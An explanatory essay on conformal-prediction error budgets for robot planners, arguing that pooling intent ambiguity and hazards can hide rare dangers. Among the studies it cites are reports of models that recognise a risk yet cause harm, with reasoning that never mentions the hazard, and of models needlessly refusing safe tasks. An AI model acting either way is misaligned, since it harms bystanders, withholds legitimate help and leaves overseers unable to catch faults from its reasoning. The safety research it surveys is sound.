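# Whether hazard avoidance should share one uncertainty budget with ambiguity about user intent

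## Misreading a request and causing harm

Robots and software agents that take instructions in ordinary language can misread what the user wants, and they can do something dangerous. Designers often limit these failures with an uncertainty budget, or error budget, which is the share of cases in which they allow the system to be wrong, such as 10%. Some designs use one budget for both kinds of failure, while others give danger its own limit or leave it to a separate component that can block an action. The choice matters most when part of the system is faulty, because the same fault may lead to an unnecessary question in one design and a fire in another.

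### Three bowls

Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to heat soup in "the bowl", and the robot's camera shows a ceramic bowl, a plastic bowl and a metal one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used a version of this scene in *Robots That Ask For Help*, with the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave", to explain why a robot should ask when it is unsure.

Ceramic is suitable for microwave cooking because microwaves pass through it, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's consumer advice page *Microwave Ovens*. Some plastic containers melt from the heat of the food inside them. Metal reflects microwaves, which makes food cook unevenly and may damage the oven. Metal in a microwave can also cause sparks and even flames, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *Fire Safety Tips for Using Microwave Ovens*. So besides not knowing which bowl the user means, the robot may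 not know which bowls are safe to microwave.

Intent ambiguity exists when an instruction has several admissible readings that lead to different actions, and the user can say which one is right. This is close to the definition in *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a method for deciding whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a wider definition, under which an expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct interpretations. Requiring that the readings lead to different actions excludes cases where the robot has nothing to ask, such as when three identical ceramic bowls are on the counter and any of them will do.

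A hazard is an action or outcome that would cause harm whether or not the user asked for it. Running a microwave with a metal bowl inside is a hazard even if the user asked for that bowl.

Researchers differ on whether to separate ambiguity from danger. In *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of kitchen instructions, an ambiguous instruction leaves a choice open at some step of the plan, and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls an instruction ambiguous if it forces an agent into "hazardous guesswork" or a request for clarification. Derner puts unsafe instructions in a separate class. A designer who includes danger in the definition of ambiguity may expect one measurement to catch both, but no measurement of ambiguity will catch an explicit request to microwave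 a metal bowl.

### Four differences

Only the user knows which bowl they meant, but the robot may be able to learn whether the plastic one will melt by turning it over and reading the label. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, tested this division with a camera-carrying robot arm, running four methods in each of nine tabletop scenarios. In two scenarios the requested object was outside the first view, and only the method that could move the camera found it. In two others the robot could see every medicine on the table but had to ask which one the person wanted. The two sources of information overlap, though. In three scenarios with hidden surfaces or small print, asking the user worked as well as looking. That holds only if the user knows the answer. A user who mistakes an enamelled steel bowl for ceramic will mislead the robot about the hazard even while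 telling the truth about what they want.

The two kinds of mistake also affect different people. If the robot picks the wrong bowl but the bowl is harmless, the user waits a little longer for soup. A kitchen fire endangers everyone in the building, most of whom gave the robot no instructions.

This is why consent works differently in the two cases. "Yes, the metal one" completely resolves the ambiguity but doesn't reduce the fire risk. Consent can still affect how a harm is weighed. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) includes it among the factors that change how much weight a potential harm deserves, with the example of a user who wants information that could hurt only that user. By this reasoning, a person can accept a risk to their own fingers, but not to the neighbours' flat. Derner also worries that asking about an unsafe instruction creates a risk of its own, because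 the robot may carry it out if the person insists.

Finally, a misread request is usually easier to reverse than physical harm, since a robot can replace a wrong bowl but can't undo a burn. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models respond to physical risk, uses reversibility to decide when a robot may fix its own failures. The robot may do so only if the failure has caused no irreversible harm and it can carry out a workable remedy. Otherwise a human has to step in. But some misreadings are permanent too. A robot that misunderstands "throw out the old letters" may destroy something its owner cannot replace. The four differences therefore describe typical cases, and a single case can have features of both kinds of error.

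### Cases that strain the distinction

Considering safety sometimes resolves an ambiguity. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, wrote 200 safety-critical scenarios for a household robot. In some, the robot must choose between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave. Once it rules out metal, one bowl remains and it has no reason to ask. If the bowls are stainless steel, plastic and ceramic, ruling out steel leaves two options, so the request is still ambiguous. Liang and colleagues treat plastic as safe, but given the FDA's warning about melting, a careful robot would check. Ivanova and colleagues sort ambiguous kitchen tasks by how the robot should respond. In 42%, the answer depends on the person's preferences, and they say the robot should always ask. In 15.5%, it depends on safety, as when any microwave-safe plate would do, and they say the robot should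 ask sparingly, although they find an obvious question more forgivable when it concerns safety.

Knowledge of hazards can thus spare the user a question, but a mistake about hazards can also lead the robot to misread what the user wants. If the robot wrongly rejects the ceramic bowl along with the metal one, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot uses it without asking, even if the user wanted ceramic.

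In other cases, one reading of the request is deadly. Ding and colleagues describe a surgeon who tells a robot to pass "the vial" from a tray that holds a harmless herbal extract and a lethal anaesthetic. This resembles ordinary intent ambiguity in that the surgeon can say which vial to pass, and the answer settles the matter. But a mistake would permanently harm the patient, who did not make the request. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the same scene can be harmless under one intention and hazardous under another. A fragile object on a countertop, for example, is safe until the robot plans to wipe the surface. A hazard check that ignores intent would have to either always block the anaesthetic or never block it, which counts against separating the two problems completely. However, an error rate that a household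 would tolerate when a robot chooses between cups is far too high when it chooses between vials.

Ding and colleagues built Ambi3D to test how well models notice such ambiguity. It contains 22,081 instructions for 703 indoor scenes, and three annotators unanimously marked each instruction as ambiguous or clear. Without special training, the existing models they tested classified between 48% and 64% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their own system, which first gathers views of every candidate object, scored 66%. It scored 85% on held-out scenes in a comparison with models they had trained on the data. The models erred in opposite directions. One small video model recognised 98% of the clear instructions but only 3% of those in which several objects fitted the name, while another caught 90% of the latter but accepted only 21% of the clear ones. The labels also don't record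 how much harm a wrong choice could do, so an instruction that could mean either of two cups gets the same label as one that could mean either of two vials.

An order can be clear and still dangerous, such as "Close the microwave" when a cat is in the path of the door. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested robot-controlling models on this order and similar ones in 91 simulated household scenes where the only safe response was to decline. When asked whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve vision-language models said yes for more than 87% of the instructions. When the same models controlled the robot, only two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, refused in more than 70% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra called 89% of the instructions risky but caused harm in 39% of episodes. Across the twelve models, harm occurred in 50% of episodes when only the image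 revealed the danger and in 25% when the instruction's original wording revealed it. The simulator does not model fire or injury, so "harm" means that it reached a dangerous configuration, such as a tissue box on a lit burner.

Asking which microwave the user meant would not have protected the cat. Except in a test designed to make refusal the only remedy, a robot could instead move the cat first. In EmbodiSafety, the most common correct response is to carry out the task under explicit safety constraints.

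### Error budgets and calibration

An error budget of 10% permits, on average, ten failures in every hundred cases. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that guarantees a system stays within this budget. To calibrate the system, engineers collect examples that resemble what the robot will meet (Ren and colleagues used 400) and label each with the correct action. A language model gives every candidate action a score between 0 and 1, and the engineers choose a threshold that about 90% of the correct actions reach. In a new scene, the robot keeps the options that reach the threshold. It acts if one remains and asks if several do.

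If the model scores the ceramic bowl at 0.50, the plastic bowl at 0.35 and the metal bowl at 0.15, a threshold of 0.30 leads the robot to ask the user to choose between ceramic and plastic. With a threshold of 0.10, it offers the metal bowl as well. A stricter budget requires a lower threshold, so a designer who wants fewer misreadings may add dangerous options to the question.

The 10% is an average, and it holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. A robot calibrated in kitchens full of ceramic may exceed its budget in a kitchen full of steel. Engineers call this distribution shift, and adjusting the scores does not always fix it. Derner cites earlier work in which corrections fitted in one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another. Every failure also counts equally toward the average, so fetching the wrong bowl ten times uses as much of the budget as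 starting ten fires.

### Four ways to handle both

The simplest design uses one threshold and one error rate for every kind of mistake, and engineers need only one set of labelled cases. Liang and colleagues, whose planner works this way, warn that because it cannot tell types of uncertainty apart, it could lead to "inadequately safe behaviors" in safety-critical systems.

A designer who divides the uncertainty budget might permit misreadings in 9% of cases and hazardous actions in 1%, and calibrate each limit separately. The hazard limit then needs its own labelled examples.

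Another approach assigns a penalty to each mistake instead of fixing error rates. In Derner's main setting, the penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. The robot estimates how likely each condition is and takes the action with the lowest expected penalty. One calculation covers both kinds of error while weighting them very differently, provided that the probabilities and penalties are sound.

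The remaining design takes hazards out of that calculation. A constraint limits a cost that the system measures separately from success at the task, and a shield checks each action just before the robot carries it out. Either could keep the metal bowl out of the microwave, no matter how sure the robot was that the user wanted it there. Anthropic combines this approach with weighing: Claude is to balance most potential harms against benefits, while a short list of hard constraints works as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions". Anthropic argues that some harms are too severe or irreversible to risk, and that fixed lines make Claude harder to sway with clever arguments. It accepts that these lines will sometimes be wrong in unusual cases. It also confines the hard constraints mainly to flagrant cases and leaves uncertain ones to judgement. A kitchen robot faces many uncertain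 cases, because a dull glaze can look like brushed steel. Its shield needs a threshold too, and will sometimes make errors.

### Failing gracefully

All four designs contain parts that can be wrong. Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework* states that resilient AI systems should "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary, a phrase it takes from an international technical specification. For this comparison, a failure is graceful if the harm is limited, the fault is visible, the system remains mostly useful and someone can repair it. Suppose the robot's material detector mistakes the metal bowl for ceramic.

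Average results can be excellent even if the worst outcome is a fire. How bad the worst outcome is depends on whether anything else would keep the machine from starting when the detector makes a mistake.

A robot's clarifying question can reveal its mistake to the user. If it asks "the ceramic bowl on the left or the one on the right?", the user may notice that one of the bowls is steel. Many faults are harder to notice. In about half of the harmful episodes that Chang and colleagues recorded, the model's written thoughts never mentioned the victim or the hazard, so a supervisor who read only those thoughts would have found nothing wrong.

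A robot can avoid causing harm by refusing every request, but then it is useless. In EmbodiSafety's single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead with a prohibited goal, but it failed to simply proceed in 49% of the tasks where that was the right response. Cui and colleagues saw the same trade-off in multi-step tasks after training a small model on safety examples. The share of cases in which the model proceeded when intervention was needed fell from 23% to zero, while needless restriction of safe tasks rose from 47% to 72%.

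An engineer may be able to fix the fault in an afternoon by adding a rule about steel bowls or raising a penalty. Recalibration requires new labelled cases, and hazards are the hardest cases to collect. Cui and colleagues used generated video because dangerous events are rare in recorded robot data and unsafe to stage.

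## One calibrated set of options

The simplest way to handle misreadings and hazards together is to put every possible action on one list, score them all the same way and keep those that score well enough. Ren and colleagues built their planner, KnowNo, on this idea in 2023. Introspective Planning (Liang and colleagues, 2024) keeps KnowNo's statistics and adds a reasoning step that considers safety. The language models in both planners are long out of date, but robot planners from 2025 and 2026 still use the same calculation.

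### From an instruction to a list of scores

KnowNo first gives a language model a list of the objects on the counter, the user's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. The model writes four different next steps, such as putting the ceramic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal one in. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and labels them A to E. It then prompts the model to pick the correct one and records the probability the model assigns to each letter as that option's confidence, written f.

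The multiple-choice format avoids penalizing plans that take more words to describe, which would happen if whole sentences were scored, because a sentence's probability shrinks as it gets longer. Ren and colleagues tried scoring whole sentences in a simulated task with vague quantities, such as "put some blocks in the green bowl". The average set grew from 2.17 options to 4.06, and the robot asked for help every time instead of 79% of the time.

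Introspective Planning adds a step before the scoring. Liang and colleagues gave the model 400 tasks with the correct options and had it explain in writing why those options were right. For a new instruction, the program finds the three most similar tasks and shows the model their explanations, and the model reasons about the new scene in the same way before it answers. If that reasoning includes the fact that metal doesn't belong in a microwave, the metal bowl's score should fall. In the "direct" version of the planner, the model then names the valid options. The "conformal" version applies a calibrated cutoff to the model's confidences, as KnowNo does.

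### How calibration sets the cutoff

A model's raw confidences are not reliable, since it may assign 0.9 to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Conformal prediction uses the confidences unchanged and sets the cutoff for including an option by how low they tend to go for correct options.

For each of N labelled past cases, the engineers compute a nonconformity score:

s = 1 − f(correct option)

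The score is high when the model had little confidence in the right answer. The engineers sort the N scores from lowest to highest and set q̂ to the one at position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where ε is the error budget and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new case, the program keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂.

With 400 cases and a budget of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st lowest score is 0.65, the cutoff is 0.35.

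The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. When it does, the correct option's confidence is at least 1 − q̂, so the option stays in the set.

This argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives correct options low confidence, which lowers the cutoff and makes the robot ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they swapped models on their kitchen tasks. Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both reached 87% correct plans against a target of 85%, but the robot needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

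The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so a robot calibrated on an unlucky batch of 400 could do worse. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate to a stricter target than the one they want. To be 99% sure that a particular batch of 400 gives at least 85%, engineers have to calibrate for about 89%. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each past sequence by its least confident correct step, so that one cutoff covers the whole plan.

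KnowNo then acts if only one option remains and asks a person for help if several do. The person picks the right option, stops the robot if that option is missing, or supplies the action if the right answer is "an option not listed here".

### What the guarantee covers

Written out, the guarantee is:

P(intended option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

Ren and colleagues extend this to a guarantee about finished tasks by assuming that the person answers truthfully and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The second assumption mattered in their kitchen experiment, where 87% of the plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

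The guarantee covers only the correct option and doesn't limit what else is in the set. A robot that always kept all five options would satisfy it. Calibration uses only the scores of correct options, and its formula has no term for harm, so the engineers never need to check what score the model gave the metal bowl in any of the 400 past cases.

The labels can still account for hazards. "Unsafe" is one of seven instruction types in KnowNo's kitchen data. When the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one and the instruction is to microwave "the bowl", the plastic bowl is the correct answer. If every label is a safe action, the robot can take an unsafe action without asking only when its set of options omits the correct one, and the budget limits how often that happens. A 15% budget therefore caps unprompted unsafe actions at 15% of all cases, but harmless mistakes count toward the same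 15%. The budget doesn't cap the number of unsafe options that the robot offers in its questions.

### Three bowls and two cutoffs

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.50 for the ceramic bowl, 0.30 for the plastic one and 0.20 for the metal one. With a cutoff of 0.35, only the ceramic bowl remains, so the robot heats the soup in it without asking. If the user wanted the plastic bowl, the robot has misread the request but done no damage.

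A designer who wants fewer misreadings chooses a smaller ε. This raises q̂, perhaps from 0.65 to 0.85, and lowers the cutoff from 0.35 to 0.15. All three bowls now pass, and the robot asks whether the user wants the ceramic, the plastic or the metal one. With a cutoff between 0.20 and 0.30, the robot would have asked a sensible question about only the ceramic and plastic bowls, but nothing in the calibration steers the cutoff into that range.

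Most users who are offered the metal bowl will know not to pick it, so the offer alone usually won't cause a fire. But a user who doesn't know the danger may pick it. If the engineers label cases by what users want, without checking for safety, microwaving that bowl counts as a success.

A low cutoff can also prevent harm. Suppose glare on the counter leads the model to give metal 0.50, ceramic 0.30 and plastic 0.20. With a cutoff of 0.35, the robot microwaves the metal bowl without asking. With a cutoff of 0.15, it asks first, and the user can object. Lowering the cutoff makes unsafe suggestions more common but unsafe actions taken without asking rarer, so a test has to count the two separately.

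### The case for folding safety in

Ruling out a hazard can settle what the user means. On a poster by Liang and colleagues, a user asks a robot to put "the bowl" on the cooktop when the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one. The metal bowl is the only valid choice, because plastic isn't safe on a hot surface. For the microwave, the only valid choice is the plastic bowl. A planner with a fixed ban on metal bowls would choose the wrong bowl for the cooktop, while one that considers what the bowl is for can choose correctly in both cases.

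People often make this kind of inference. Ivanova and colleagues base their view of when a robot should ask on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs. Nobody expects a cook to ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, and someone who wants them unwashed has to say so. Similarly, a person who points at the microwave and says "the bowl" has probably ruled out metal already. The danger of microwaving metal is therefore evidence about which bowl the person means, which is a good reason to include it in the same score.

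In *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, Mullen and Manocha (2024) did this by multiplying each option's confidence by the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the option is "possible and safe" in the scene. Suppose those probabilities are 0.95 for ceramic, 0.80 for plastic and 0.05 for metal. The three confidences become 0.475, 0.24 and 0.01. Even a cutoff of 0.15 now excludes the metal bowl and leaves the user a sensible choice between ceramic and plastic. In tests on a real robot, LAP needed over 33% less human help than earlier methods at a success rate of 70%. Mullen and Manocha evaluated it mainly by success and help rates, so the results don't show how many dangerous actions it prevented.

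The weakness of multiplying is that high confidence can offset a low safety score. If the user explicitly asks for the metal bowl, the model's confidence in that option may be 0.98. If the model also misjudges the bowl's safety as 0.20, the product is 0.196. That is above the cutoff of 0.15 and every other option is close to zero, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

### Testing for unsafe options

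Ren and colleagues measured how often the robot succeeded and how often it asked for help. Liang and colleagues argue that these measures miss important errors. If a user asks for "the soda" and the robot offers Coke, Sprite and an apple, KnowNo's measure counts a success because the right drink is on the list. Liang and colleagues therefore added several measures, including the over-ask rate, which is the share of clear tasks in which the robot asks anyway. The unsafe contamination rate is the share of all cases in which the set includes an unsafe option, and the unsafe rate is the share in which the robot is certain of an unsafe action and takes it without asking.

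Their benchmark, Safe Mobile Manipulation, extends KnowNo's kitchen tasks with trays, pans, plates, clothing and electronic devices, and with an oven, a grill and a deep fryer to put them in. The main test used 400 tasks for calibration and 200 for testing, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the model and a target success rate of 85% for the conformal planners. Liang and colleagues report these results:

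| Planner | Success | Asked for help | Over-ask rate | Unsafe option in set | Unsafe action without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Introspective Planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Introspective Planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The reasoning step clearly reduced needless questions, but its effect on safety is harder to judge. The conformal version of Introspective Planning put an unsafe option in 6 of its 200 sets, compared with 14 for KnowNo, but it took three unsafe actions and KnowNo took two. With two events in 200 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so we can't tell from these counts which planner acts more safely. KnowNo's constant questions may also have prevented some unsafe actions, since a robot doesn't act while it stops to ask. With the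 older GPT-3.5, KnowNo took one unsafe action, while the conformal version of Introspective Planning took none and had no unsafe options in its sets. A stronger model probably wouldn't make the planner more dangerous, so chance is the likelier explanation.

The direct version did best on both safety measures, although it offers no guarantee. Calibration probably explains part of the gap. To reach its target, the conformal version must set the cutoff low enough for most correct options to pass, which also lets some wrong ones through. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that when the underlying model reasons poorly, conformal prediction may keep a very broad range of options, including unsafe ones. With these models, a designer had to choose between a guarantee about intent and a safer list.

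In a further test with only safety-critical tasks, KnowNo succeeded in 83% of them, close to its 85% target, but 64% of its sets contained an unsafe option. Its success rate was almost the same as in the mixed test, while the share of sets with an unsafe option was nine times as high. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that coverage and safety are separate quantities. The direct version of Introspective Planning had unsafe options in 6% of its sets, and the comparison did not include the conformal version.

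### One score for several doubts

A plastic bowl may score 0.30 because the user probably means the ceramic one, because the model lacks information about whether this plastic melts, or because the camera image is blurred. The first doubt can be settled by asking the user, but the second calls for reading the bowl's label and the third for a better look. KnowNo and Introspective Planning combine all three uncertainties in one number, and their only remedy is to ask the user. This limitation is behind Liang and colleagues' warning about safety-critical systems.

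The fifth option on the list, "an option not listed here," has a similar problem. In the safety benchmark, Liang and colleagues instruct the model to select it if the task itself is unsafe, as with drying a shirt in the microwave. This option can therefore mean either that the right plan is missing from the list or that the robot shouldn't do the task at all. Under KnowNo's rules, the person then supplies the missing action. That works well for a missing plan, but a person who wants the shirt dried may repeat the unsafe request.

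Liang and colleagues also tried calibrating on the complete set of valid options instead of a single valid option. For the three bowls, the candidates would be combinations such as "ceramic and plastic", and the guarantee would cover the exact valid combination, which excludes metal. This is closer to a safety guarantee. However, the method returns several combinations, and the robot considers every option that appears in any of them, so it will consider the metal bowl again if even one combination includes it. The resulting sets were so broad that Liang and colleagues preferred the single-option method.

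KnowNo also performs poorly on harder tasks. Ivanova and colleagues tested it on 800 tasks from AmbiK, their collection of kitchen instructions, with a target success rate of 80%. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it never asked for help, whether the ambiguity concerned safety or personal preference. For the safety tasks, its sets of options contained only 12% (GPT-3.5) and 6% (GPT-4) of the keywords that identify the intended action. On KnowNo's own kitchen tasks, the same team measured a success rate of 79%, not far below the original result.

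Ivanova and colleagues attribute the lack of questions to overconfident models, which give nearly all the probability to one option. But overconfidence alone should have the opposite effect. If a model often gives the correct option almost no probability, calibration pushes the cutoff towards zero and the robot asks constantly. The lack of questions may instead be due to candidate lists that didn't contain the intended plan, and may also be partly due to the keyword measure, which gives no credit for "an option not listed here". Calibration can only keep or discard options the model has proposed, so it can't recover the ceramic bowl if the model never lists it.

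### Later planners

Recent work has mostly tried to make calibrated planners ask fewer questions or become more capable. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) train the language model itself to produce smaller sets, so that the robot asks less. In simple simulated worlds, this reduced the number of questions compared with other training methods while keeping KnowNo's guarantee. During training, the program repeatedly recalculates the cutoff. When the correct option passes it, the model incurs a penalty equal to the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong option exceeds the cutoff. If the ceramic bowl is correct and passes a cutoff of 0.15, a plastic bowl at 0.30 produces a penalty of 0.15. The metal bowl at 0.20 also passes but adds nothing, because only the highest-scoring wrong option counts. Swapping the plastic and metal scores would leave the penalty unchanged, because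 it takes no account of whether a wrong option is dangerous.

Some designers skip calibration. *MIGU* (2026) describes a robot that combines the direction a person points with a model's estimate of which object fits the request. The robot uses the model's confidence only to rank the objects, on the grounds that reliable calibration would need a huge set of labelled cases from the same setting. Letting the robot ask one yes-or-no question raised its planning success from 83.3% to 91.7%. Ren and colleagues needed only about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, but those cases came from one office kitchen with 18 kinds of object. When Liang and colleagues tried KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on 100 unfamiliar scenes, it succeeded 80% of the time instead of the intended 85%, a shortfall small enough that it could be chance.

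Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, go furthest towards separating kinds of uncertainty within one budget. Their robot generates several possible movements and uses a learned simulator to predict the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words and judges which one matches the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. Conformal prediction then produces a set of these options. If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out, and if it contains several, the robot asks the user what they meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot treats this as a missing skill, asks a person to take over and learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenes over earlier methods that don't calibrate the model.

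This design drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it makes, and it shows that one error budget can support several responses. But it has no response for hazards. If the user asks the robot to put the metal bowl in the microwave and the arm can place it there, the outcome matches the instruction and the robot proceeds. A designer could label such cases "none of the above", but the robot would then treat the danger as a missing skill and ask a person to show it how to microwave the bowl.

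## How a pooled budget can hide a rare hazard

A single error budget limits a robot's average error rate across all its tasks. If dangerous tasks are rare, they barely affect that average, so the robot can fail most of them and still stay within budget. How rare the hazards are also determines how many labelled cases engineers need to correct the problem.

### The inequality

Suppose 3% of a kitchen robot's tasks involve a hazard, such as a metal bowl next to the microwave. Out of 1,000 tasks, 30 are hazard tasks. A budget of 10% allows 100 failures, so the robot could fail all 30 hazard tasks and 70 ordinary ones without exceeding it. A budget of 1% allows ten failures. If all ten are hazard tasks, the robot fails a third of the hazard tasks.

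In general, let α be the budget (KnowNo's formulas call it ε), p the share of hazard tasks, and e₁ and e₂ the error rates on hazard tasks and ordinary tasks. The robot is within its budget when

p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₂ ≤ α

The second term can't be negative, so p × e₁ is at most α. Dividing by p gives

e₁ ≤ α/p

If a pooled budget caps the average error rate at α and a fraction p of tasks involve hazards, the error rate on hazard tasks can be as high as α/p. It reaches this limit when every error falls on a hazard task, so the average alone can't guarantee a lower one. With a 10% budget and hazards in 3% of tasks, α/p is 333%, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 100%, so the budget guarantees nothing about hazards.

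The same is true of KnowNo's kitchen experiment. Ren and colleagues drew their seven types of instruction equally often, so about 14.3% were of the "unsafe" type. The robot could have failed every unsafe instruction and still stayed within their 15% budget. In software, the rare category can be much smaller. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude classified 998,481 actions by agents that use Anthropic's models, and that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most irreversible actions are harmless, but even a 1% pooled budget doesn't limit failures in a category this rare.

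### Where the errors fall

The real error rate on hazards may be far below α/p. If the model is as confident about the right answer in hazard tasks as in other tasks, the error rates for both will be similar. If it is less confident in hazard tasks, errors will concentrate there. With 400 calibration tasks and a budget of 10%, the cutoff comes from the 361st lowest score, which leaves 39 tasks whose correct option misses the cutoff. About 12 of the 400 would involve hazards, and all 12 could be among those 39. The engineers would find out only if they checked the hazard tasks separately.

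*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a system for diagnosing skin lesions that met its overall guarantee. Its sets of possible diagnoses included the right one more often than required for ordinary moles, but less often than required for every other class, including melanoma. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports the same problem for the rarer class of molecules in computer searches for drugs. Using a separate threshold for each class corrected it.

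A pooled rate can also lead a designer to choose the more dangerous of two systems. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a check that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones from real sessions. Combining the two sets gives about 49 errors in 10,052 actions, a pooled error rate of 0.5%. The check's fast first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, so its pooled error rate would be about 8.5%. By that measure the full check looks far better, although it misses more than twice as many dangerous actions. There are good reasons to prefer the full check, since frequent false alarms would make the agent tiresome to use, but a designer can weigh those reasons against the missed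 dangerous actions only by looking at both rates, as Anthropic does.

### Shrinking the whole budget

One remedy is to make the pooled budget so small that the error rate on hazards is acceptable even if every error falls on a hazard. To limit errors on hazards to 1% when hazards make up 3% of tasks, the designer sets the pooled budget to 1% × 3%, or 0.03%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that this works for every group that makes up at least the chosen share of cases, including groups the designer never thought of.

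A budget this small needs a lot of data. The position that sets the cutoff, ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉, has to be on the list of N scores, which requires N + 1 to be at least 1/α. With fewer cases, the method can keep its guarantee only by including every option. If hazards make up 3% of tasks, the numbers are as follows:

| Pooled budget | Highest possible error rate on hazards | Calibration tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
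| 10% | 100% | 9 |
| 1% | 33% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 3.3% | 999 |
| 0.03% | 1% | 3,333 |

Labelling 3,333 tasks is feasible, since it would take about twelve and a half hours at the speed Ren and colleagues reported for single-step tasks. The bigger problem is that the robot's questions could become less useful. With exactly 3,333 tasks, the cutoff equals the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct option in any of them. A single strange scene can push the cutoff close to zero, and the robot will then keep nearly every option in every task. It will ask which spoon to fetch as often as it asks about the microwave, and it will offer the metal bowl as an option more often than before.

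Barber and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about numerical predictions, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Their example requires cutting the budget only to a tenth of its size, and they still call the resulting ranges extremely wide. They also prove that no method can do meaningfully better if it must protect every possible group above a certain size without assumptions about the data. But this limit doesn't apply when a designer can say in advance which group needs protection.

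### Calibrating each kind of case separately

In Mondrian conformal prediction, engineers sort the cases into groups and calibrate a separate cutoff for each. The guarantee, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it, then holds within every group k:

P(correct option is in the set | the case is in group k) ≥ 1 − α

The groups may depend on the situation, on the correct answer or on both. If they depend on the correct answer, which the robot doesn't know in advance, the program compares each candidate answer with the cutoff for the group that candidate would belong to.

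*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's predictions, derives a minimum of ⌈1/α⌉ − 1 calibration cases for each group, which is 19 cases for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. If hazards occur in 3% of tasks, engineers would have to record about 3,300 tasks in ordinary use to collect 99 hazard cases. The shrunken pooled budget requires almost exactly the same number, so a separate limit saves data only if engineers collect hazard cases on purpose, for example by staging 99 dangerous scenes. Even without staging, a separate limit lets ordinary tasks keep their own cutoff, so the robot doesn't have to ask more questions about spoons.

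Ninety-nine hazard cases is a bare minimum, because the 1% miss rate is again an average over possible calibration sets. Any one batch of 99 has about a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) of producing a cutoff that misses more than 1% of hazards. To be 95% sure of staying under 1%, the engineers need 299 hazard cases, which would take roughly 10,000 tasks from ordinary use to collect. For the 99% confidence that Ren and colleagues chose, they need 459 hazard cases.

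Small groups cause other problems. In a natural sample of 400 tasks, about 12 would involve hazards, and 12 cases can't support a limit below 1/13, or 7.7%. When the required position isn't on the list of scores, some programs use the highest score as the cutoff without giving a warning. By the calculation in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, that cutoff would cover about 92% of hazard cases instead of the intended 99%.

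Thresholds based on few cases are also unstable. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compared one shared threshold with separate ones for twelve groups of survey respondents, aiming for 90% coverage in each. With the shared threshold, coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%. Separate thresholds raised coverage in the lowest group to 92.5%, but they also raised it in groups already above the target, and the overall gap widened.

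### Collecting hazard cases on purpose

Real hazard cases are scarce even for a company with a widely used product. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it. Fifty-two cases can't support a limit below 1.9%, however good the check is.

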